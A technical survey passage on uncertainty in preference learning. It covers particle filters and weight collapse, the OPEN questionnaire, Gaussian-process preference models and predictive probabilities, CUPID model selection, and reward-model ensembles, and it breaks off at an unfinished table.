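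Where a program draws the particles matters much more. The prior p(θ) is the easiest choice, but it may place few particles where the posterior turns out to be. The program can instead draw from any proposal distribution q(θ) that covers the posterior, as long as it multiplies each weight by p(θ)/q(θ). If q were the posterior itself, all the weights would be equal.

Suppose the person in the example picks the option with more of the feature ten times in a row. The four particles then give a mean of 1.86 and a standard deviation of 0.36. A normal prior with the same starting mean and standard deviation would give a posterior mean of 2.1 and a standard deviation of 0.75. The standard deviation from the particles is less than half as large because no particle lies above 2 and reweighting cannot add one.

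### Weight collapse and effective sample size

After those ten answers, the particle at 2 has 86% of the total weight and the particle at 1 has 13%. This is weight collapse: the program still stores all its particles, but only a few affect the results. The standard measure is the effective sample size,

ESS = 1 / Σ Wᵢ².

It equals N when the weights are equal and 1 when one particle has all the weight. In the example it is 3.47 after the first answer and 1.31 after the tenth.

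If all N particles start with equal weights, the effective sample size (ESS) after one pairwise answer is at least N times the average probability the particles gave that answer. This is because no probability exceeds 1, so the sum of the squared likelihoods is at most the sum of the likelihoods. For example, if the particles gave the answer a probability of 50% on average, the ESS is at least N/2. The ESS therefore collapses only after surprising answers or many ordinary ones.

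The formula uses only the weights, so it can misstate the accuracy of a particular estimate. If the program drew 100 particles from the prior in the example, the formula would give an ESS of about 87 after one answer, but the estimated mean would be about as accurate as one from 106 posterior draws. *How to Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality* (Surace, Kutschireiter and Pfister, 2017) describes a more serious failure, which occurs after resampling.

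### Resampling

Resampling replaces the weighted particles with N equally weighted ones. In the simplest version, the program draws N times with replacement, choosing each particle with probability equal to its weight. Heavy particles get several copies, and light ones tend to disappear. In the four-particle example, resampling after the first answer would have a 62% chance of removing the value −1. Systematic resampling, which picks particles at evenly spaced points along the cumulative weights, adds less randomness but would still have a 55% chance of removing it.

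After resampling, all the weights equal 1/N, so the formula gives an ESS of N even if every particle is a copy of the same one. Surace and colleagues explain that resampling improves the sample only later, when the copies move apart. Particle filters usually track something that moves, such as a vehicle, so the copies separate naturally. Most preference questionnaires assume that the person's preferences stay fixed, so the copies remain identical unless the program moves them.

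Sørensen and colleagues model rankings as well as pairwise preferences. Their program resamples when the ESS falls below a threshold, which they suggest setting at half the number of particles. It then moves each particle with a few steps of MCMC until more than half of the particles are distinct. The number of distinct particles is useful to report alongside the ESS, because the ESS doesn't account for duplicates.

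### How OPEN asks and updates

OPEN works as follows:

1. GPT-4 lists ten features of news articles, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance.
2. The program draws particles from a normal prior centred on zero for each feature weight. The prior is wider for features that GPT-4 ranked higher.
3. It considers every question that compares two options with exactly two features each, and picks the one with the greatest expected information gain.
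4. GPT-4 turns this question into ordinary language and invents an example for each option.
5. The program weights each particle by the probability it gave to the person's answer, fits a normal distribution to the weighted particles and draws new ones from it.

The expected information gain is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual particles' predictions. Entropy measures how unpredictable an answer is, so the gain is large when particles make confident but conflicting predictions. For the first question in the four-particle example, the gain is 0.97 − 0.80 = 0.17 bits.

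The prior gives GPT-4's ranking considerable influence. It multiplies the spread of the i-th feature by 1.2 − 0.12i, but the paper does not specify where i starts. If i runs from 0 to 9, the top feature's spread is ten times the bottom one's. If i runs from 1 to 10, the bottom feature has no spread, so its weight stays at zero whatever the person answers.

Because both options in every question have two features, the answers contain no information about the overall level of the ten feature weights, just as comparisons between items contain none about the overall level of their scores. Real articles may have different numbers of these features, so a prediction that compares an article with three of them to an article with one depends partly on the prior.

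### Refitting a normal distribution

Drawing new particles from a fitted distribution prevents duplicates, and it can produce values beyond the range of the old particles. The formulas printed for the fit in OPEN's Appendix B cannot be right, however. They give the mean as

μ = Σ Wᵢ / N,

where the Wᵢ are the normalised importance weights. These sum to 1, so μ would be 1/N regardless of the answers, and the particles' values would play no part. In the four-particle example, the formula gives 0.25 whether the person picks A or B. The standard deviation printed below it has the same problem, since it measures the spread of the importance weights and not of the particles. The standard formulas are

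μ = Σ Wᵢ θᵢ and Σ = Σ Wᵢ (θᵢ − μ)(θᵢ − μ)ᵀ,

where Σ on the left of the second formula is the covariance matrix.

The main text instead describes the step as fitting a Gaussian to the products of weights and particles. Taken literally, that would also be wrong, because with the unnormalised weights from the example, the products average 0.556 instead of 0.934. These are probably errors in the notation and not in the software, since OPEN's predictions could not have improved during the conversation if the mean never changed with the answers.

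Even a correct fit loses information. In the example, a normal distribution with mean 0.934 and standard deviation 1.014 puts 18% of its probability below zero, compared with 11% for the particles. Such distortions should be modest in OPEN, because a normal prior and a logistic model of the answers always give a single-peaked posterior.

Losing the covariance would be worse. Appendix B prints a standard deviation but no covariance matrix, which suggests that OPEN treats the ten feature weights as independent. Suppose two weights start out independent, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the person compares the two features until the difference between their weights is known exactly. Each weight then has a standard deviation of 0.71, but their sum still has its original standard deviation of 1.41 because the comparisons carry no information about it. If the program refits the two weights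 as independent, both the sum and the difference have a standard deviation of 1. This overstates the uncertainty in the difference and understates the uncertainty in the sum. OPEN asks only about differences and refits after every answer, so small errors of this kind could build up over a conversation.

### What the OPEN study tested

Handa and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform for research studies, and assigned 39 to 48 of them to each of six conditions. Participants answered questions for five minutes and then chose one article from each of 15 pairs, which were the same for everyone. The articles' headlines and opening summaries came from the *New York Times*.

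After each answer, the researchers computed the accuracy on the 15 pairs and subtracted the accuracy before the first answer. They integrated this gain over time and called the result time-integrated delta accuracy. Faster learning gives a higher score.

The full version of OPEN scored highest. Given the same questions and answers, its particles predicted choices better than GPT-4 did from reading the conversation. When OPEN made the predictions, its own questions also worked better than pairwise questions written by GPT-4. Participants did significantly worse when they had to interpret lists of features instead of questions worded by GPT-4. When GPT-4 made the predictions, open-ended questions far outperformed pairwise ones, but OPEN cannot yet use open-ended answers.

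The learned weights also predicted choices better than participants' own rankings of the ten features did. This result supports estimating the weights from choices instead of asking people to state their priorities.

The evidence is fairly thin. Each condition had different participants, and a single test pair changes a person's accuracy by 6.7 percentage points. The paper reports the scores only in a bar chart, with error bars of one standard error. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so a current model might predict better from the same conversation.

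The study does not test whether the posterior spread is right. OPEN predicts whichever article has a predictive probability above 50%. With a linear model and a normal distribution over the weights, this is always the article that scores higher under the mean weights, apart from sampling noise. Doubling the spread would change the probabilities but not the predicted choices. The spread affects accuracy indirectly, by influencing which questions OPEN asks. Handa and colleagues list explicit uncertainties as an advantage of OPEN, but testing them would require comparing the predicted probabilities with the choices people made. The main condition had 44 participants and 660 test choices, enough for at least a rough check.

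### Three later uses

*An Interactive Framework for Finding the Optimal Trade-off in Differential Privacy* (Yang, Rehn and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest version of the method. Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one person's data, usually by adding noise during training, which lowers accuracy. The program shows a decision-maker a hypothetical curve of privacy against accuracy, and the decision-maker picks the best point on it. The preference has two weights that sum to 1, so only one number is unknown. The program draws samples of that number from the prior and, after each choice, multiplies each sample's importance weight by the likelihood of that choice, without resampling.

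They report two measures, averaged over 30 runs with simulated decision-makers. One is regret, the utility lost by choosing the program's recommendation instead of the best option. The other is the average distance between the posterior samples and the true weights, which reflects both the samples' spread and the error in their mean. On both measures, their method did better than the baselines on most tasks. The second measure did not change significantly when they set the assumed noise in the answers somewhat too high or too low. However, they drew the simulated decision-makers' true weights from the same distribution as the prior, so the tests could not show how well the method works when the prior is wrong.

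*QUIVER* (Burnat, 2026) applies a particle filter to design problems with several competing objectives. The program divides a budget between evaluating designs, asking which of two outcomes the person prefers, and asking how far one objective would have to change to make two outcomes equally good. It uses 2,048 particles and resamples when the effective sample size (ESS) falls below half that number. Questions about equally good outcomes are more informative than simple comparisons, but they also shrink the ESS faster. The model assumes normally distributed errors in the answer, so a particle whose prediction is off by three standard deviations has its weight reduced by a factor of 90 relative to one that is exactly right.

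On the hardest benchmark, QUIVER's average regret was 2.82, compared with 3.77 for a version that learned no preferences and 3.90 for versions that used only one type of preference question. Burnat describes this as a 25% improvement. But each method had only five runs, and the standard deviations were 1.4 for QUIVER and 0.91 for the version without preference learning. If the runs are independent, the difference between these two is about 1.3 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

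Burnat names final entropy as a measure of the remaining uncertainty but does not report its values, which would be hard to interpret. The program computes entropy from the importance weights, which all become equal after resampling. The entropy then returns to its maximum, 11 bits for 2,048 particles, even if the particles have converged on a narrow range of preferences. It can still be used to compare questions before the next resampling, but it does not measure how much the program has learned since the start.

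In *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences*, Fukuda and Inoue (2026) estimate the share of a population that would choose each of seven products. Each question offers a subset of the products, and the model assumes that people choose each one in proportion to its overall share. When a question offers two products, this is the Bradley-Terry model. The program also estimates how often people skip questions of each length, and favours questions that are informative and likely to get an answer.

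In simulations with 100 questions, this rule gave a final squared error of 0.0119 when the program searched all 120 possible questions and 0.0117 with a faster approximate search. Random questions gave 0.0130, and choosing questions by information gain alone was worse, at 0.0152. An error of 0.0117 corresponds to about 4 percentage points per product. The paper gives no measure of variation between runs, so the smaller differences may not be meaningful.

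Fukuda and Inoue use 2,000 particles and resample after every answered question, without moving the copies afterwards. Even if the answers contained no information and the weights stayed equal, 100 rounds of random resampling would leave only about 40 of the original values. Informative answers would leave fewer. The posterior mean may still be reasonably accurate, but an interval or tail quantile based on a few dozen distinct points would be unreliable.

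The paper also proves a lower limit on the expected squared error, averaged over the prior. The limit depends on the smallest share that any product can have. With seven products, that share is at most one seventh, so after 100 questions the limit cannot exceed 0.0003. The observed errors are about 40 times that, so staying above the limit does not show that the particle filter is accurate.

| Study | Unknown preference parameters | How the program renews the particles | What the study reports |
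|---|---|---|---|
| Handa and colleagues | 10 | Draws new ones from a fitted normal distribution after each answer | Gain in accuracy on 15 test pairs |
| Yang and colleagues | 1 | Does not renew them | Distance from the true weights, regret |
| Burnat | 2 or 4 | Resamples when the ESS falls below half | Regret, number of questions of each type |
| Fukuda and Inoue | 6 | Resamples after each answer | Squared error, lower limit on average error |

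None of the four studies reports the final effective sample size (ESS) or the final number of distinct particles, although QUIVER computes the ESS throughout. The studies mainly test the posterior mean and the decisions based on it, so they give little evidence that the posterior spread is right.

### Why weighting fails with many parameters

Sampling from the prior works for Yang and colleagues largely because their preference model has only one unknown. With more unknowns, a sample has to be close to the right value for all of them at once, and very few samples from the prior are.

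The effective sample size (ESS) falls quickly as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose the prior and posterior are both normal with the same centre, and the answers shrink the standard deviation to a fraction s of its original value in every dimension. Each dimension then multiplies the expected ESS by about s√(2 − s²), which is 0.66 for s = 1/2 and 0.35 for s = 1/4. The table gives the number of prior samples needed for an ESS of 100.

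| Unknown parameters | Posterior half as wide as the prior | Posterior a quarter as wide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 290 |
| 2 | 230 | 830 |
| 6 | 1,200 | 56,000 |
| 10 | 6,200 | 3.8 million |
| 64 | 3 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10³¹ |

These figures are optimistic, because a posterior centred away from the prior mean needs more samples. But only the directions that the answers narrow increase the number of samples needed. With ten features and a handful of answers, the posterior may be almost as wide as the prior in most directions, so a few thousand samples can be enough. The last row corresponds to the 64 last-layer weights in the Atari experiments, where weighting prior samples would be hopeless if the data narrowed every direction.

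Surace and colleagues found the same exponential growth in simulations of a moving target with 10 to 50 dimensions. They measured how long it took the ESS of 10,000 particles to fall to 10. That time was roughly inversely proportional to the number of dimensions, and it grew only with the logarithm of the number of particles. Multiplying the number of particles by ten therefore adds a fixed amount of time before collapse.

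Collapse can also make the estimate worse than having no data. In the same simulations, the mean squared error per dimension was 1 for an estimate from the prior, and the best possible filter would have reduced it to 0.5. After the weights collapsed, the error rose to 2 because the estimate was then a single, essentially random particle. Resampling helped only temporarily, and the weights collapsed faster as the number of dimensions grew.

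Surace and colleagues recommend a filter without importance weights. It moves all the particles towards values that fit the observations, so each one continues to count equally. In their experiments, adding dimensions did not cause the same breakdown in this filter. The rule for moving the particles uses a function that takes a lot of computation to evaluate exactly, so they used an approximation known to be accurate for linear problems like their test case. Pairwise choices follow a logistic curve rather than a linear one, so the result may not hold for preference questionnaires.

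## Predicted preference probabilities from Gaussian-process models

Weighted samples work poorly when a preference model has many unknowns, and a reward function that can take any shape has as many unknowns as there are options. A Gaussian process describes all the unknown rewards with one joint normal distribution, so a program can store means and covariances instead of samples. *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Chu and Ghahramani, 2005) shows how to fit a Gaussian process to pairwise choices. It also gives a short formula for the predictive preference probability, which makes it easy to see when that probability differs from the plug-in probability.

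### A distribution over reward functions

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, which here assign a reward to each option. The rewards for any list of options follow a joint normal distribution. Before any answers arrive, every reward has mean zero, and a function called the kernel sets the covariances. The basic kernel that Chu and Ghahramani use is exp(−κ/2 × squared distance between the options' features). Every reward then has a variance of 1, and the covariance between two rewards falls from 1 towards 0 as their options become less alike. An answer about one option therefore shifts the estimates for similar options and barely affects those for very different ones.

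The answers follow a probit model. The person's impression of each option is its reward plus some normally distributed noise, and the person picks the option with the higher impression. If d is A's reward minus B's and s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two noise terms, the person picks A with probability Φ(d/s), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Φ has almost the same shape as the logistic function.

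With this likelihood the exact posterior is not normal, so Chu and Ghahramani use the Laplace approximation:

1. They find the rewards of the compared options that maximise the prior times the likelihood. They prove that this search is convex, so it cannot get stuck at a false peak.
2. They measure the curvature at the peak and centre a normal distribution there with matching covariances.
3. They extend the result to any new option through its kernel covariances with the compared ones. This gives every option a mean and a variance, and every pair a covariance.
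4. They set κ and s to the values that make the observed choices most probable.

The posterior spread is calculated as if κ and s were known, although they are estimated from the same data. Chu and Ghahramani mention averaging over κ and s as the fully Bayesian alternative, but warn that the computation might be prohibitive.

The computing time grows with the cube of the number of distinct options and hardly depends on the number of comparisons. In a test with 201 documents, raising the number of training pairs from 100 to 1,000 left the time per fit almost unchanged. The time for a competing support vector machine grew roughly as the number of pairs raised to the power 2.2.

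Each comparison depends on two rewards, so it adds off-diagonal terms to the curvature matrix in step 2. The Stanford slides, which combine a Gaussian process with the Bradley-Terry likelihood, print this matrix as diagonal. Taken literally, that would treat each comparison as a separate measurement of each reward. In a constructed example, the rewards of two options have independent priors with variance 1, and 100 people split evenly between the options. The posterior standard deviation of the gap between the rewards is then 0.20, while that of their sum stays at 1.41 because comparisons provide no information about it. With a diagonal matrix, both are 0.28.

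*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) extends this approach to people who cannot tell similar options apart and to people with several conflicting utilities.

### From a normal gap to a probability

Suppose that the posterior for the gap d is normal with mean m and variance v. The person picks A if d plus the noise is above zero. The noise has mean zero and variance s² and is independent of the uncertainty about d, so the sum is normal with mean m and variance s² + v. The predictive probability is the chance that this sum is positive:

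P(A preferred to B) = Φ(m / √(s² + v)), where v = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

The plug-in probability, Φ(m/s), leaves out v, the uncertainty about the gap. Including v has the same effect on the prediction as adding noise to the answer, and pulls the probability towards 50%.

The covariance term can greatly affect the predicted probability. With a mean gap of 1, a noise variance of 1 and two rewards with a variance of 1 each, the plug-in probability is 84%. The predictive probability is 72% if the rewards are uncorrelated and 82% if their covariance is 0.9. High covariances are common in a Gaussian process because similar options share most of their uncertainty. The model may therefore predict confidently which of two similar robot movements a person prefers, even when its estimates of both rewards are very uncertain.

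For the Bradley-Terry model, the average of σ(d) over a normal distribution has no closed form. The usual approximation replaces σ(x) with Φ(x√(π/8)), which has the same slope at zero. Averaging this with the probit formula and then converting back gives

P(A preferred to B) ≈ σ(m / √(1 + πv/8)).

The correction can change which of two predictions is more confident, as two constructed gaps show. A gap with mean 2 and standard deviation 2 has a plug-in probability of 0.881 and a predictive probability of about 0.777. For a gap with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.5, the plug-in probability is 0.818 and the predictive probability is about 0.807. Numerical integration gives predictive probabilities of 0.775 and 0.806, so the approximation is good here.

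A program that consults a person whenever its confidence is below 80% would therefore act alone on both pairs if it used plug-in probabilities, but would ask about the first pair if it used predictive ones. The reversal can also occur when two options are compared with a common reference. Suppose option A's lead over the reference has a posterior mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, and option B's lead has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the posterior is jointly normal, a person choosing between A and B is more likely to pick A, but B is more likely than A to beat the reference.

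### Why accuracy misses the difference

As with OPEN's predicted choices, averaging over a normal posterior never changes which option in a pair is the favourite. The gap plus the noise is distributed symmetrically about m, so it is positive more than half the time exactly when m is positive. The same is true for logistic noise and any other noise symmetric about zero. Accuracy depends only on whether the favourite won, so plug-in and predictive probabilities give the same accuracy.

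The two methods can have the same accuracy but still differ in the quality of their probabilities. Suppose 1,000 pairs all have a gap with mean 2 and standard deviation 2, and people pick the favourite in 777 of them. Both methods are right 77.7% of the time, but the plug-in method predicted 88%, so it is overconfident, while the predictive method is well calibrated. The predictive method also has a better (lower) log loss, at 0.53 compared with 0.57 for the plug-in method. Log loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the answer that occurred.

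Chu and Ghahramani took five regression datasets, including one of house prices, and treated the item with the higher value as the preferred one. They trained on 100 to 1,000 pairs and tested on 20,000. With the basic kernel, the Gaussian process made errors on 12.1% to 17.8% of pairs, compared with 13.3% to 20.4% for the support vector machine, and it was significantly better on three datasets. These are good results for the posterior mean, but they don't test the variance of the gap between two items' utilities, because the error rate doesn't depend on it.

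### When averaging does change the choice

If the posterior for the gap is lopsided, averaging over it can predict a different favourite than plugging in the mode. In a constructed example, 60% of the posterior probability is at a gap of +0.2 and 40% is at −3. Plugging in the mode, +0.2, gives a probability of 0.55 that the person picks A. Averaging gives 0.6 × 0.550 + 0.4 × 0.047 = 0.349, so the person will probably pick B. The two predictions differ because the preference for A at +0.2 is slight, while the preference for B at −3 is strong.

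Using the posterior mean instead of the mode would help here. The mean gap is −1.08, which correctly makes B the favourite, although its plug-in probability of 0.25 for A is too low. The mean can also pick the wrong favourite. If the gap has a 30% chance of being +5 and a 70% chance of being −1, its mean is +0.8 and the plug-in probability for A is 0.69, but averaging the probability over the posterior gives 0.49. A program that predicts the next answer should therefore use the averaged probability, which narrowly favours B. If the program has to maximise expected reward, it should use the mean gap, which favours A because A's possible advantage is so large.

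A Gaussian process with the Laplace approximation cannot show such a reversal, since it always gives the gap a normal distribution centred at the mode. The exact posterior under a probit likelihood has only one peak, because the search in step 1 is convex, but it can still be skewed. The error from ignoring this skew is often small. In the earlier three-to-one example, the Laplace approximation gives a predictive probability of 65%, compared with the exact value of 66%. Averaging over weighted samples, as in preference questionnaires, makes no assumption about the posterior's shape and would capture the skew if there are enough samples.

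### Answer noise and information

The predictive probability depends on m and v only through the ratio m / √(s² + v). Any other predicted probability is therefore ambiguous too, like the two 50% predictions earlier, because it can come from a small gap with no uncertainty or a larger gap with high uncertainty.

Entropy can separate the two. The entropy of the predictive probability is the expected answer noise, meaning the average entropy of the answer if the gap were known, plus the information that the answer would give about the gap. OPEN uses this second part, the expected information gain, to pick its questions. The table shows the split for the two gaps above and for a third with no posterior uncertainty, computed with the logistic likelihood and numerical integration.

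| Gap: mean, standard deviation | Plug-in probability | Predictive probability | Predictive entropy (bits) | Expected answer noise (bits) | Information about the gap (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| 1.24, 0 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0 |
| 1.5, 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.03 |

The first two gaps have the same predictive probability and predictive entropy, but only another answer about the first would give the model new information. Publishing either the gap variance or the information next to the probability would let readers see this difference.

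*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) proposes asking the question that is most informative in this sense. On three preference tasks that the researchers built from regression datasets, this rule gave clearly higher accuracy than choosing questions at random, for the same number of answers.

### Teaching a robot to play mini-golf

Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, used the information rule to teach robots. They modelled the reward with a Gaussian process, which can favour hitting a ball with moderate force. The earlier driving studies assumed that a reward is a weighted sum of features, which is always highest at the extremes and so can only favour hitting the ball as hard or as softly as possible.

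The researchers first tested the method on a simulated car with four features and a simulated ball-tossing robot with two. The simulated person had a random reward function, either linear or quadratic, and gave noisy answers to up to 200 questions. They ran each experiment five times and reported the results as graphs. When the true reward was quadratic, the Gaussian process predicted choices better than a linear model, whose results varied widely from run to run. When the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, but the Gaussian process eventually matched it. In both tasks, choosing the questions worked better than asking random ones.

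The last result depends partly on the test set. Most random trajectories are dull, with the car creeping back and forth or the robot missing the ball, so the researchers selected a varied subset for testing. They note that on a much larger subset, random questions might do as well as or better than chosen ones.

The graphs include the log-likelihood of the test answers, which, unlike accuracy, depends on the gap variance. But the test answers were noiseless, whereas the predictive probability describes noisy ones. If a person would pick A 70% of the time, the correct prediction is 70%, yet this test would have scored a prediction of 100% higher. The test therefore doesn't measure whether the predicted probabilities match how often people choose each option.

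In the study with real people, a Fetch robot arm played a version of mini-golf with eight targets. The robot could vary only the speed and angle of its shot, and it did not know where the targets were. Ten participants each gave every target a different score from 2 to 9, and then answered 50 questions about pairs of shots: 15 for each of three methods and 5 random ones as a test. Finally, they watched the best shot according to each method and rated it from 1 to 9.

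| Method | Accuracy on test questions (± standard error) | Rating of the final shot (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 0.74 ± 0.04 | 6.9 ± 0.6 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 0.62 ± 0.06 | 5.1 ± 0.7 |
| Linear reward, chosen questions | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 3.4 ± 0.7 |

The Gaussian process with chosen questions was significantly better than both alternatives on both measures (p < 0.05). The accuracies correspond to 37 correct predictions against 31, out of only 50 test answers, so the ratings are more convincing evidence. Accuracy on random pairs also seems to be a weak guide to behaviour, because the other two methods were equally accurate, but participants rated the shot from the one that used a Gaussian process 1.7 points higher.

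The uncertainty matters in this study because it determines the questions, and it depends partly on how Bıyık and colleagues fix the overall level of the rewards. They set the reward to zero at an arbitrary reference point and argue that this loses no generality. This changes the prior, although the model can still represent the same preferences. Under their kernel, the gap between two options that are far from the reference and from each other has a variance of 2, while the gap between the reference and a distant option has a variance of only 1. Before any answers arrive, pairs with a larger gap variance are expected to give more information, so the choice of reference influences which questions the robot asks first. Drawing functions from the ordinary kernel and subtracting each one's value at the reference would have fixed the level without changing any gap.

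The other detail is the formula for expected answer noise. A good approximation, in bits, is

√(c / (c + v)) × exp(−m² / (2(c + v))), where c = (π ln 2 / 2) s² ≈ 1.09 s².

The printed formula uses the noise variance of one option where it needs the variance of the difference, which is twice as large. Suppose each option has a noise variance of 1 and the gap between the options is known to be exactly 1.5. An answer then provides no information, but the printed formula gives 0.24 bits. The researchers check their formula by comparing a trajectory with itself, which correctly gives zero. This check cannot reveal the error, because the mean gap and the gap variance are then both zero and the noise variance cancels out. If their software had the same error, it would overvalue questions with fairly clear answers.

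### CUPID

Six years later, Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake (2026), in *CUPID in the Model Zoo*, used the same probability formula to help people choose a language model. CUPID looks for one model that a person or team can keep using for a particular job, within a limit on money and on rounds of questions. It assumes that the person has several hidden objectives, such as low cost or short answers, and maintains a Gaussian process for the models' utilities under each objective. Each round goes as follows:

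1. CUPID shows the person two models' answers to the same prompt, and the person picks one. They can also add a comment, such as a wish for something cheaper.
2. It updates the utilities.
3. It multiplies its belief in each objective by the predictive probability that the objective gave to the person's pick, then rescales the beliefs to sum to 1.
4. It scores every model by its mean utility plus 1.5 standard deviations, averaged over the objectives. It adds a bonus for models that fit the comment, as judged by another language model, and subtracts penalties for price and recent use.
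5. It takes the two models with the highest scores into the next round.

Step 3 would give different results with plug-in probabilities. Suppose two objectives are equally probable and both favour the first model shown, one by the gap of 2 with standard deviation 2 and the other by the gap of 1.5 with standard deviation 0.5. If the person picks the second model, the predictive probabilities above raise the belief in the first objective from 50% to 54%, while the plug-in probabilities lower it to 40%. The plug-in calculation ignores that a surprising answer is more probable when the gap is poorly known.

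The score in step 4 leaves out uncertainty about which objective applies. If two equally probable objectives give a model utilities of +1 and −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average standard deviation is 0.1, but the standard deviation of the model's utility across both objectives is about 1.0. The exploration bonus therefore understates how much there is to learn about models that suit one objective and not another.

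Nguyen and colleagues first tested CUPID on 25 OpenAI models, with another language model playing the user and judging each pair from the models' specifications. CUPID settled on a model that met the simulated user's requirements in all 20 runs. A baseline that imitates the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, with one Bradley-Terry strength per model, succeeded in 13 runs, and a simple rule that usually tests the models with the best win rates succeeded in 17. CUPID also succeeded every time without the comments, but in two of the four settings it then needed at least one more round on average. In a second test, with 17 strong models from several providers, CUPID again succeeded every time, compared with 20% for the arena baseline and 80% for the simple rule. The simple rule was slightly cheaper than CUPID.

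Fifty-one people then used CUPID and the arena baseline side by side, without knowing which was which, and rated the model each one recommended at the end.

| Rating | CUPID higher | Equal | CUPID lower | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying within budget | 58.8% | 29.4% | 11.8% | < 0.001 |
| Quality | 43.1% | 23.5% | 33.3% | 0.50 |

The budget result is unsurprising, since the baseline ignored cost and participants saw what each system had spent before they rated it. Quality ratings did not clearly differ. CUPID did best when 15 participants chose text models by their own unstated criteria; 67% rated its quality higher than the baseline's and 13% rated it lower (p = 0.058). It did worse than the baseline when 14 participants had explicit requirements; 36% rated its quality higher and 57% rated it lower (p = 0.54). Nguyen and colleagues see CUPID's advantage growing as objectives become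 vaguer, but results from groups this small can only suggest such a trend.

Nguyen and colleagues prefer the probit model partly because they expect it to give well-calibrated uncertainty. Their experiments measure cost, convergence and ratings, and the versions of CUPID they compare differ in the comments and the cost penalty but treat the posterior spread the same way. One could test calibration directly by recording the predictive probability before each choice and comparing it with what the participant picked. CUPID already computes that probability in every round.

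## Ensembles and variance outputs as stand-ins for a posterior

A reward model built on a language model has millions or billions of weights, too many for Metropolis sampling or importance weighting. To estimate its uncertainty, most researchers train several copies and treat their disagreement as the posterior spread. *RewardUQ* calls these ensembles the predominant approach. An alternative that requires less compute is to give one network a second output for the variance of each reward.

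### Where the spread comes from

To build an ensemble, engineers copy a pretrained language model several times, attach a new output layer with random weights to each copy, and train every copy on the comparisons. The copies, called members, differ in their starting weights and usually in the order of the data. Some ensembles also resample the data. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) randomly gave each comparison a weight of 2 or 0 with equal probability, separately for each member, so each learned from a different half of the data. Engineers use the mean and standard deviation of the members' scores for an answer as if they came from posterior samples.

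Dropout imitates an ensemble with a single network. It switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, and normally stops when training ends. To estimate uncertainty, engineers leave dropout on after training and score the same answer many times. The scores vary because each pass uses different units. The spread depends partly on the share of units the engineers chose to switch off, so it does not necessarily shrink as comparisons are added.

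In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) used ensembles and dropout to approximate a posterior over rewards for simulated agents, applying dropout only in the last layer. They also used the spread of the reward estimates to decide which pairs of recorded movements to show a person. Choosing pairs on which the ensemble members disagreed worked best.

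### When members resemble posterior samples

An ensemble can produce exact posterior samples in one simple case, where rewards are a weighted sum of features, the prior on the weights is normal, and people give numerical ratings with normally distributed errors. For each member, the program draws a weight vector from the prior, adds fresh random errors to all the ratings, and finds the weights that best fit the resulting ratings, with a penalty for moving away from the drawn vector. The random draws make the members disagree in directions that the ratings do not cover, and the added errors produce the right amount of disagreement in the other directions.

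An ordinary ensemble with different seeds lacks both ingredients. If engineers freeze everything below the output layer and add the usual squared penalty on the weights, there is only one best set of weights, so every seed leads to the same model and the spread is zero however many comparisons the ensemble is trained on. When the whole network can change, different seeds lead to different models, but nothing ensures that their spread matches the posterior's width.

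Resampling the comparisons helps when there are many of them but can fail badly when there are few. In the three-to-one example, four answers drawn with replacement are all wins for A 32% of the time, which makes the maximum-likelihood gap infinite.

Error that all members share is a more serious problem. In a constructed example, each member's error is the sum of a shared error with a standard deviation of 1 and an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The disagreement among members reflects only the independent error, although each member's total error has a standard deviation of 1.12. Averaging five members reduces this only to 1.02.

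Shared pretraining can cause such errors, because all the members start from the same representation of text, which may leave out the same information for each of them. Training on the same comparisons can also cause them. If the people who label answers favour long ones, every member learns to score long answers higher. A true posterior would not solve the labelling problem, because it also treats the labels as accurate.

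### Why scores need centring

Suppose three ensemble members score two answers to the same prompt (1, 0), (3, 2) and (5, 4). Each answer's score has a standard deviation of 2, but the gap between the answers is 1 for every member, so each predicts that a person would pick the first answer 73% of the time. Someone who saw only each answer's mean and standard deviation and treated the scores as independent would give the gap a standard deviation of 2.83 and predict about 62%.

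Ensemble members can predict the same preferences and still differ in the level of their scores, because comparisons cannot determine that level. In a language-model reward model, the level is arbitrary for each prompt, since people only compare answers to the same prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that this makes the minimum or median of several members' scores meaningless. For example, if one member scores two answers (1, 0) and another scores them (3, 4), the minimum scores for the two answers are 1 and 0, which favours the first answer. Subtracting 5 from both of the second member's scores changes none of its predictions, but the minimums become −2 and −1, which favours the second answer.

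Eisenstein and colleagues remove the problem during training with a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, which pulls the scores towards equal distances above and below zero. (Their printed formula adds this penalty to a quantity that training maximises, so the sign must be a misprint.) In the three-member example, every member would then score the answers (0.5, −0.5), and the spread would be zero. The two members that disagree would score them (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), and taking the minimum would correctly give a tie.

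The penalty applies only to training pairs, so each ensemble member's reward level can still drift on unfamiliar answers. Reporting the standard deviation of the reward gap between two answers avoids this problem, because subtracting one reward from the other cancels each member's level.

### Mean, minimum and spread penalties

Engineers who train a language model against an ensemble have to turn the members' scores into one reward. In the constructed table below, five members, whose scores are centred, score three answers, and the sound answer is actually the best.

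| Answer | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − ½ variance | Mean − standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
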